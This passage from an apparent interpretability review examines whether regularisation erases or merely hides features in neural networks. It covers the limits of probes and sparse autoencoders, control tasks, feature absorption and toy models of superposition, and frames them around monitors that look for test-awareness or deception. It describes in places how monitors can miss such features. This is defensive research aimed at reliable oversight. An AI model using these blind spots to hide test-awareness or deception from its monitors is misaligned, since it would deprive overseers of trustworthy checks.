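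The theorem does not cover quantised models. Their rounded weights lie on a grid of separate points, which also has no volume, so the proof gives no reason to expect the weights to avoid a collision. Still, the researchers found no collisions when they tested models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, including a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters.

The theorem guarantees very little for a monitor, because it sets no minimum distance between two representations, and noise or rounding can obscure a small one. Nikolaou and colleagues give a method for recovering a prompt from its activations and prove that the method tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the closest candidate tokens, but the theorem allows that distance to be tiny.

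The theorem also doesn't establish how hard a feature is to read. The recovery method works through the text one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until the activations match. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2 without error, taking about 28 seconds per prompt on average. But this method would give a monitor only the prompt, which it almost certainly had already, and would not show whether the model had recognised the prompt as a test.

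Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true of information about the prompt, but a probe can fail because the model never computed the feature. For example, a prompt that contains a large number determines that number's prime factors, yet few people would say that a model represents the factors before it has worked them out.

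### Reading what nobody asked about

Probes can test directly whether a network keeps particular features that its current task doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested this on three models that accept both images and text. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes to read other properties of the image from the model's activations.

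One image set contained computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, and some scenes had added noise or blur. Each question about these scenes identified its target object by shape and any other properties needed to single it out, as in "gray rubber cube". The table gives probe accuracy on each model's best layer. The row about people comes from a second image set, made up of ordinary photographs.

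| Property | Mentioned in the question? | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise in the image | No, but noise can change the answer | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target's shape | Always | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target's colour | If needed | 12% | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Target's size | If needed | 50% | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Target's material | If needed | 50% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
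| Whether a photograph shows a person | No | 50% | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Four properties of background objects | No | 50% | 65–87% | 57–87% | 56–85% |
| Target's position on a 3 × 3 grid | No | 11% | 37% | 30% | 28% |

Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy as near the ceiling for everything except position. That fits the first two rows and the row about people, but it overstates the accuracy for background objects, where some probes barely beat guessing. Both perfect scores are for properties that the question names or that can affect the answer. The models clearly keep a good deal of information that the question doesn't ask about, though probes recover it less accurately. The experiment can't show whether the weaker features faded inside the model or were never clear, and the added noise may have made some objects hard to identify.

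The same study shows how a model can ignore a feature without erasing it. A model chooses its reply from its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mattered most for the reply. When the probes had only these two, their accuracy on all the background properties fell to exactly chance, even though the information was present in the activations.

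Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) name these two possibilities in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. In *representational compression*, a network irreversibly removes irrelevant information from its activations. In *readout compression*, the information stays in the activations, along directions that do not affect the next step. Suppose a layer stores a in one activation and b in another, and the output is 1 × a + 0 × b. The output discards b, but a probe on the layer can still read it perfectly.

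Kalburge and Lengyel looked for representational compression in small networks trained on tasks with a known best solution. In one task, the network received noisy signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons and had to estimate the single stimulus behind both. A few numbers hold everything needed for the best possible answer, including how uncertain to be. Yet a decoder could reconstruct all 100 inputs from the hidden layer about as well as from a network that copied them. But the hidden layer had 200 units, twice the number of inputs, so it had enough room to keep them all.

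Two cases turned out differently. Some networks trained only on weak signals then had to handle stronger ones. At first they represented both the stimulus and its uncertainty well, but they gradually lost information about their inputs. By the end they could still estimate the stimulus, but they treated every estimate as equally certain. They had discarded information about uncertainty, which the best solution needs and an overseer would probably want.

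The other case was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. It had 13 units to follow sequences of 40 measurements, and it lost information about earlier measurements. But it kept more irrelevant detail than the best solution would, even when the researchers cut it to five units.

### Loss from architecture and loss from training

Layers lose some information for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) examined nine image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which apply the same filters to each small patch of their input. For each layer, they measured how much of the variance in an input patch a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output for that patch.

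In seven of the nine networks, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last layer whose filters span several pixels. The best predictor of the share was the number of directions in which the patches varied, divided by the number of outputs available to describe them. Layers with enough outputs kept almost everything, regardless of depth.

Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and repeated the measurement. The trained weights kept slightly less than the random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the original nine plus four trained on smaller images). Depending on the network, the trained weights kept between 10 percentage points less and 4 points more on average. Most of the loss therefore came from the shape of the layers, and training changed the loss only a little.

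These figures overstate what a whole network loses. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the output at one position can contain information missing from another. A stronger decoder would also recover more. In many networks, information can bypass a layer through a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Transformers use these connections throughout, which is one reason to expect them to lose less than a plain stack of layers.

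A high score can also be misleading. Networks trained to distinguish 10 classes scored higher in their last layer than networks trained on 100 classes, by 98% to 75% for one design and 93% to 49% for another. The difference came from what reached the last layer. With only 10 classes to tell apart, the earlier layers had probably already removed much of the variation, so the last layer had less to preserve.

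Finding out what training does to a feature requires comparing that feature before and after training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using images that each had a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained networks to classify one of the three and then trained linear decoders to read all three.

Even before training, a decoder could read every feature from the networks better than chance, and it could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one design. Training strengthened the feature that the task needed and made the others fainter without erasing them, since a decoder could still read them better than chance. All these image networks were trained with the same weight decay, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of weight decay from that of the task.

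Training can also make a useful feature harder to read if an easier one does the same job. When shape and colour always occurred together, so that either was enough to give the right answer, the network relied on colour. In some layers, shape became harder to read than it had been before training.

The clearest failure involved a feature that is harder to compute. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 bits that contained an easy feature and a hard one, an XOR, which records whether two values differ. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the correct label only 80% of the time and the hard one predicted it 90% of the time. Decoders could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones.

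Yet the input bits that make up the hard feature were still readable. Decoders could recover individual bits with about 80% accuracy even when those bits were no use for the task. Errors compound when the bits are combined. If a decoder reads each bit correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, the XOR computed from its readings is right 68% of the time for two bits and 56% for four, where chance is 50%.

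Many of the features that overseers care about are probably combinations of this kind. For example, recognising that a request is a test may depend on several clues that mean little separately. If a network can do its task with a simpler cue, it may keep slightly blurred versions of all the clues but never combine them.

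## Can probes and sparse autoencoders tell a missing feature from an unread one?

Neither probes nor sparse autoencoders alone can tell a missing feature from an unread one. Both can miss a feature that the network still represents, and a probe can also succeed on a feature that the network never computed. Researchers can distinguish most of these cases by trying several readout methods in a fixed order and comparing the results with suitable controls.

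### What a successful probe shows

An accurate probe shows that information is available in a representation, but not that the network uses it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) examined both for grammar in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They estimated that the structure of an average English sentence (which word depends on which) amounts to 31.2 bits. A probe with exactly the design of an attention head in BERT, an early transformer, extracted up to 28.0 of those bits. Yet none of BERT's own learned heads computed attention weights that closely resembled the sentence's structure. The heads could use the grammar, but whether they do remains an open question.

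A powerful probe can also learn to compute a feature on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. This concern applies to language models because they map different prompts to different representations.

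Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the *control task*. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

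| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe does almost as well on random labels, so we learn little about ELMo from its success.

Selectivity can also change which of two representations looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from word identity being easier to access there. Similarly, a probe might be less accurate after a network is regularised because words have become harder to memorise, even though the feature is intact.

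Low selectivity suggests that a probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation, but it doesn't prove this. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a random-label task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper had ranked it as the most selective. Each word keeps the same random label, and the representation encodes the word, so the probe's score on random labels may still depend partly on information in the representation.

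A control is more informative when it reproduces a specific shortcut that the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's chain of thought into another run will let the model recover the answer. Vectors from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe for whether a model has recognised a test might need a control for the length or formatting of the test prompts.

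### Why a probe can miss a feature

A probe's form affects how much information it recovers. Pimentel and colleagues tried a more constrained probe, modelled on earlier work, that treats both words in a pair symmetrically. It recovered only 23 bits of grammatical information, which underestimates what BERT's attention heads can read by 5 bits. Their *architectural bottleneck principle* is that a probe should have the same design as the component that might use the information, so a linear final layer calls for a linear probe. If such a probe fails, the component cannot use the feature in its present form, but a more complex component might still recover it.

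A shortage of labelled examples can also make a probe fail. Take the earlier model of a feature that shifts activations by +a or −a along one direction, with noise of standard deviation 1, and suppose the layer has 4,096 dimensions with the same noise in each. A researcher with n labelled examples, half of each kind, estimates the direction by subtracting one average from the other. Every dimension adds a small error to the estimate, and the probe's accuracy is about

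Φ( a² / √(a² + 4096/n) ).

| Strength a | 400 examples | 4,000 examples | 400,000 examples | Direction known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.5% | 96.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 75.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 50.1% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

With 400 examples, a clear feature (a = 2) looks like a much weaker one, and a feature at a = 0.1 looks erased. Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, so the exact figures would differ. But a fair comparison of two networks has to use the same number of examples for both.

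A third cause of failure, which affects only frozen probes, is drift: the feature's direction has turned.

### Tools that follow variance

Some tools begin by finding the directions in which activations vary most. Lampinen and colleagues showed that this can hide a feature. Their network had learned an easy feature and a hard one equally well, but when they kept only the two directions of greatest variation, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature and no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

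The hard feature was no less important to the network's output than the easy one. Pushing the activations far enough along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's output for that feature on every input, without changing its output for the easy feature. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller push than flipping the easy one, because the hard feature accounted for less variance.

The gap in variance seems to arise because the network learns hard features later and because there are more ways to represent them. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of the input bits it depends on. Features present in 10% of the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

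These biases would be hard to correct for because they vary with network design. Plain convolutional networks represented an object's colour more strongly than its shape. Networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly, although colour was easier for both to learn.

When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved further down the ranking of directions. A feature can therefore vanish from a plot of the top few directions because other features have grown. Scores that compare two networks' representations have the same weakness. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

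Sparse autoencoders also favour features that account for more variance, because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance increases the error by only about 0.1% of the total variance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

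An SAE may therefore be a poor tool for monitoring rare behaviour. However, packing 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions creates a lot of interference. If real networks have less superposition, as Cammarata argues, their features should be easier to recover.

High scores on real activations do not settle the question either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but kept some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs nearly matched normal ones on how well human concepts could be read from them (0.69 against 0.72) and on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90).

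### The autoencoder's own regulariser

An SAE is itself a regularised network. Its training limits how many dictionary entries, called *latents*, are active at once, so its output can lose a feature that the language model still represents.

Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 to itself, at right angles to everything else, and its activation on some input is x. The SAE reports a strength z. In the classic design, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to z:

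(x − z)² + λ|z|.

For positive z, the slope of this expression is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is less than λ/2, the slope is positive for every positive z, so the minimum is at z = 0. The best report is therefore

z = max(x − λ/2, 0).

With λ = 1, the SAE encodes an activation of 3 as 2.5, one of 0.6 as 0.1 and one of 0.4 as zero. More training would not help, because these values exactly minimise the objective. A probe on the same activations could read the feature at any of these strengths if the noise were low.

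*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives the same threshold and looks for shrinkage in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. With its settings, the threshold is about 0.51. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original activations' length. Refitting the SAE's output weights without the penalty undid 24% of the damage the reconstructions did to the model's predictions. But refitting did not change which inputs activated each latent, so it could not recover a feature that had fallen below the threshold.

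Newer designs avoid the shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces an SAE that separates the choice of which directions to use from the estimate of how strong they are. *TopK* SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the k strongest latents for each token, but if k is 64, they leave out the 65th strongest feature. Further training of the language model could strengthen one feature and so push another from 64th to 65th place. The second feature would then disappear from the SAE's output even though it hadn't changed.

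Overlap between features can make an SAE miss some of them even without a penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but an SAE with the lowest possible training loss outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could establish from the activations that the third feature was present, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activations. A better method would still detect the second feature, because every combination of non-negative strengths that fits the activations includes at least 0.2 of it. The paper also proves that recovery becomes exact when features are so rare that they almost never occur together.

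### Latents with gaps and latents that blend

The pressure for sparsity can also create gaps in a latent that appears to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE latent for Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although a linear probe detected the initial S from the same activations. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's as the first latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

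In *feature absorption*, an SAE switches off a general latent when a more specific one can carry the same information, because this lowers the penalty on total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, both active at strength 1. Two separate latents have a total activation of 2, but a single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only √2, about 1.41. The SAE therefore reduces its loss by including the "starts with S" direction in the latent for "short" and switching off the general "starts with S" latent. In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only together with another.

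Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in wider and sparser SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) illustrates absorption with a latent for US cities that doesn't activate on New York or Detroit. A latent that appeared to track deception could also fail to activate on one common kind, such as faked test results. An overseer who checked only the texts that activated the latent most strongly would not notice the gap.

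The number of active latents matters too. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE set to use 11 latents per input learned the features exactly. With 5 latents, every latent blended features that tend to occur together. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others blended features.

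The wrong dictionary scored better on mean squared error, the usual measure of quality. With 5 latents allowed, the blended SAE had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. If regularisation changed how many features a model uses at once, the number of latents that suited the original model could be wrong for the regularised one, which would also make the two SAEs differ.

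### Disagreement between training runs

If an SAE trained on the original network has a latent with no counterpart in an SAE trained on the changed network, the feature may still be present, because SAEs trained on the same network also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its input and output weights both pointed within about 45 degrees of those of its best match in the other SAE. Only 42% of latents were shared for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

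Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in the other SAE was almost at right angles to it. Even with nine SAE training runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs did.

An SAE may lack a latent for a direction that is still present in the network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Under a looser matching rule, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable latents from different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently. They were active less often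 than the stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%), and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. Disagreement between SAEs trained on two different networks is therefore evidence that one network has lost a feature only if it exceeds the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same network.

One proposed remedy is to regularise the SAE more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of working latents found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. They also tested *steering* by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations and checking whether the text shifted towards the concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

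The penalty achieved this partly by disabling about 90% of the latents. In the steering experiment, the unregularised SAE had 16,384 working latents and the regularised one had 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

The steering comparison is also less favourable than it looks. It excluded latents without a valid explanation, which removed none of the 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but 115 of the 300 from the regularised one. If those 115 count as failures, the success rate becomes 8.0% against 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller and more repeatable dictionary may be good for steering, but it is poorly suited to showing that a feature is absent, because it lacks many latents from the start.

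### An ordered test for erased, moved and faint features

Probes are better suited than SAEs to testing whether a known feature has survived a change to a network. The test needs labelled examples, some of them held back for scoring, that are balanced for length, topic and other shortcuts the probe could use. Each score on the changed network should be reported with the score from the same test on the original.

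1. **Frozen probe.** Apply the old probe to the changed network. If it works as well as before, the feature is still readable in the same place. If it fails, the feature may have been erased, moved or become faint, so the next step is needed.

2. **Affine realignment.** Run ordinary unlabelled text through both networks and fit the linear map, plus a constant, that best converts the new activations into the old ones. Then apply the frozen probe to the converted activations. If this restores its accuracy, the feature has moved along with the general layout of the representation. Failure is inconclusive, because the fit follows variance and may neglect a weak feature.

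3. **Fresh linear probe.** Train a new linear probe on the changed network and another on the original, with the same number of examples. If both do equally well, the feature has moved in a way the realignment missed. If the new network's probe is worse but still better than chance, the feature has become faint, at least for linear readers. More examples will show whether a shortage of data is part of the reason.

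4. **Fresh nonlinear probe.** Do the same with a small nonlinear probe, and check its selectivity. If it succeeds where the linear one failed, the information remains in a form that a linear probe cannot read, perhaps because the network has recoded it or because other features overlap with it. Alternatively, the probe may be computing the feature from other information about the input.

5. **Untrained-network control.** Train the same fresh probes on a network of the same design with random weights. If they do as well there, their success on the changed network does not show that anything the original network learned about the feature has survived. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so a fresh probe for that feature would pass whatever training had done. The grammar probe of Pimentel and colleagues did much worse on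 an untrained model, so its success on BERT did reflect training.

The second step can detect some features that the third misses, because it finds the feature's new direction without new labels, and unlabelled text is plentiful. For a feature at a = 0.1 in the earlier calculation, a fresh probe trained on 400 examples scores 50.1%. The old direction scores 54.0% if it was accurate and the realignment recovers it exactly. Telling 54% from chance with reasonable confidence takes at least about 600 test examples.

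If every probe performs at chance, the feature may have been erased or may be too faint to detect. Researchers can find the probes' detection limit by adding an artificial feature of known strength to the activations and weakening it until the probes fail. They can then report that any remaining trace of the real feature is probably below that limit for the kinds of probe they tried, which is easier to defend than a claim that it has been erased.

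## What do common penalties do to features in small models?

In small models, strong weight decay can erase features, starting with the rarest, and it makes the surviving features easier to read. Other penalties and added noise mostly change how a network arranges its features across neurons. The clearest evidence comes from very simple models in which researchers choose the features and can see which ones are missing without a probe.

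### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to pass a list of n numbers through a narrow layer and reproduce them on the other side. Each number is a feature, and most features are zero on any given input. The narrow layer has only m dimensions, far fewer than n. In the version that Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use, the network computes

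h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b),

and training minimises the squared difference between y and x. Row i of W, or Wᵢ, is the direction in which the narrow layer stores feature i. If Wᵢ has a length near 1, the network can reproduce the feature well. If its length is zero, h does not depend on the feature at all, so no reader of h could recover it. This is erasure in the strict sense.

In one of Elhage and colleagues' examples, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. The features differed in importance, meaning how heavily the loss weighted errors on them. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged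 as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues explain these arrangements as a balance between two terms. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the layer represents more features. The second rises as their directions overlap, because an active feature then disturbs the outputs for others (interference). In this version it never pays to store more than m features. A ReLU can cut off small or negative disturbances, and rare features seldom occur together, so with a ReLU the extra features can be worth the interference.

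A narrow layer can leave features out even without a penalty. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave a network 10,000 equally frequent and important features, with 50 active on an average input. In narrow layers, the features still split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length. The layers always represented more features than they had dimensions, and wide enough layers represented all of them. The width needed to represent all n features grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Here that is about 265 times an unspecified constant. When features differed in frequency, the rarest were the last to get a direction as the layer widened. Comparing a regularised network with an unregularised one of the same width can therefore help show whether a feature is missing because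 of the penalty.

### Weight decay keeps the frequent features

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the layer represents. Most of their experiments had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, with an average of one active feature per input. Each active feature's strength was drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. In one main version, a feature's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common feature appeared in about 13% of inputs, the 100th in 0.13% and the last in 0.013%.

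They count a feature as represented if its direction is longer than one half:

φ½ = (number of features with ‖Wᵢ‖ > ½) / n.

With small weight decay, φ½ was close to 1, so the layer represented nearly all the features, using overlapping directions. With large weight decay, φ½ fell to roughly m/n. For a layer of 100 dimensions, that is a drop from nearly 1,000 features to about 100, and the remaining features were mostly the most frequent ones.

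"Small" decay settings here include negative ones, which push every direction towards a length of 1 instead of shrinking it. In a larger version with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues got nearly all features represented with a setting of −1, while a setting of just 0.1 reduced φ½ to about m/n. The experiments show that decay can control superposition, but nearly all features were represented only at a negative setting, which isn't weight decay in the usual sense.

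A weight decay setting near 0.5 came closest to making the layer store exactly the m most frequent features at right angles. Stronger decay removed features that the layer could have stored without overlap. These settings are harsh. At the peak learning rate of 0.01, a setting of 0.5 shrinks each weight by 0.5% per step, 50 times the earlier example of one part in 10,000.

It is hard to tell from the loss that rare features are missing. When the layer keeps only the frequent features, the loss is close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the missing ones. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, losing the rarest of the 1,000 features raises the loss by only 0.013% of what it would be if the model represented no features.

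Even when φ½ is high, some features can be hard to read. In layers that represented every feature, only about m²/2 features (50 in a layer of 10 dimensions) had long directions with little overlap. The rest tended to be rarer, with shorter directions and larger overlaps, which made them harder to read.

### Why rare features go first

A calculation for one isolated feature illustrates why frequency matters. Suppose the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and let s be its squared length. When the feature is active with strength v, the network outputs sv (ignoring the bias b), so the squared error is v²(1 − s)². The feature is active in a fraction p of inputs, and the average of v² is 4/3. Adding an L2 penalty of λ times the squared weights gives a total of

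(4p/3)(1 − s)² + λs.

The slope of this expression is −(8p/3)(1 − s) + λ. Setting it to zero gives the best value,

s = max(0, 1 − 3λ/(8p)).

The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to how often it occurs, but the penalty is the same for every feature.

| Frequency p | s at λ = 0.001 | s at λ = 0.01 | Length of direction at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
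| 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.004 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.003 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.01, the penalty removes every feature with a frequency below 0.00375. If 1,000 features had the frequencies described above, only the 35 most common would remain, even in a layer with room for all of them.

φ½ can't distinguish faint features from erased ones. The feature with p = 0.004 counts as unrepresented because its direction is shorter than one half, yet a probe could read it perfectly if there were no noise.

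The zeros in the table are values that training approaches gradually, so a feature listed as zero can remain faintly present for a long time. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, a feature with p = 0.001 whose direction starts out short loses about 0.015% of its length per step. After 20,000 steps, it still has about 5% of its initial length.

If the loss weights errors on a feature by its importance I, then Ip replaces p in the formula. A rare feature can therefore survive if the training loss weights errors on it heavily enough. A feature that only an overseer cares about may be rare and also have little weight in the loss.

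The formula does not apply when weight decay is separate from an adaptive optimiser's gradient step, as it was in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their optimiser, a modified version of AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. This scales up the small gradients of rare features but leaves the decay unchanged, so the cut-off is no longer at 3λ/8. Frequent features still tended to survive in their experiments, so the illustration is right about the order in which features are lost, but its numbers do not apply.

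### Fewer features, less interference

The penalty that removes some features also makes the remaining ones less entangled. Suppose a layer of 1,000 dimensions stores all 10,000 of Guo and colleagues' features, with 50 active at a time, and their directions overlap as little as geometry allows. By Guo and colleagues' formula, the variance of the interference along any one direction is about

50 × (4/3) × (10,000 − 1,000) / (1,000 × 9,999) = 0.06,

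which is a standard deviation of 0.245. An active feature has an average strength of 1, so it stands out by about four standard deviations. This corresponds to a = 2 in the table of faint features in the first section, where a probe misses 18% of cases at one false alarm per 1,000.

If the layer instead stored only 1,000 features at right angles, they would not interfere and a probe could read each one perfectly, but the other 9,000 would be lost. Whether weight decay helps or hurts a monitor therefore depends on how common the monitor's feature is.

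Less overlap would also help researchers who don't know in advance what to look for. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a simple comparison with known examples of deception can mislead under superposition, because unrelated features may point in partly the same direction.

However, removing superposition makes the model perform worse. Liu and colleagues found lower losses in models with more superposition. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves for a related model that when features are very rare, the advantage of superposition over storing features at right angles grows with width. Existing language models already have a lot of superposition, Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest. Liu and colleagues also suggest encouraging it to improve the performance of small models. Following this advice would keep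 more rare features but make all of them harder to separate.

### L1 penalties and shared neurons

An L1 penalty on activations adds λ times the sum of their absolute values to the loss. When Elhage and colleagues applied one to the narrow layer of their toy model, superposition disappeared, though the loss rose. They interpret the penalty as removing features below a threshold of importance, especially those that don't align with single neurons.

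An L1 penalty on activations depends on how they align with individual neurons. An activation of length 1 on a single neuron has a penalty of 1. If an activation of the same length is spread evenly over k neurons, each neuron has an activation of 1/√k and the total penalty is √k. Spreading it over 100 neurons therefore makes the penalty ten times as large. An L2 penalty on the activations would be the same however many neurons the activation was spread over.

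In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. show that a penalty can put several unrelated features on one neuron, even when there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, and the usual explanation is superposition. In this case, however, the random starting weights happen to give two features their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Lecomte et al. found that neural noise could have the same effect.

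*Incidental polysemanticity*, a write-up of the work, describes an autoencoder much like the toy model, with an L1 penalty on its hidden activations. A winner-take-all process among the neurons leaves each feature carried by one of them. Lecomte adds that the penalty was strong enough to align every feature completely with a single neuron.

Such collisions are common for the same reason that shared birthdays are. If 1,000 features each settle on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs should start out on the same neuron, even though there are ten neurons per feature. Training may separate some of them.

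How many pairs keep sharing a neuron probably depends on the data. The features in this experiment never occurred together, so two of them could share a neuron without causing errors, one as positive values and the other as negative. If they sometimes occurred together, they would cancel each other out, and training could separate them to reduce the resulting errors.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a polysemantic neuron alone is not enough to tell whether a layer is short of room. Sharing a neuron has little practical effect on monitoring as long as the features rarely occur together, because a probe can tell them apart by sign, as in the earlier example of h = f₁ − f₂. But a researcher who labelled each neuron by its strongest activations could easily record one feature and miss the other.

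### Dropout

*Dropout* sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero at each training step. People often worry that dropout and L2 penalties make networks harder to interpret by encouraging them to spread each concept over several neurons.

Under dropout, a feature is much more reliable during training if it is spread across many neurons. Suppose the dropout rate is 50% and the network doubles the surviving activations to keep the average constant. If one neuron carries the feature, the signal is absent half the time and twice its proper strength the other half. If k neurons carry it equally, the reading along the feature's direction has a standard deviation of 1/√k times the feature's strength, which is 100% for one neuron, 32% for ten and 10% for 100.

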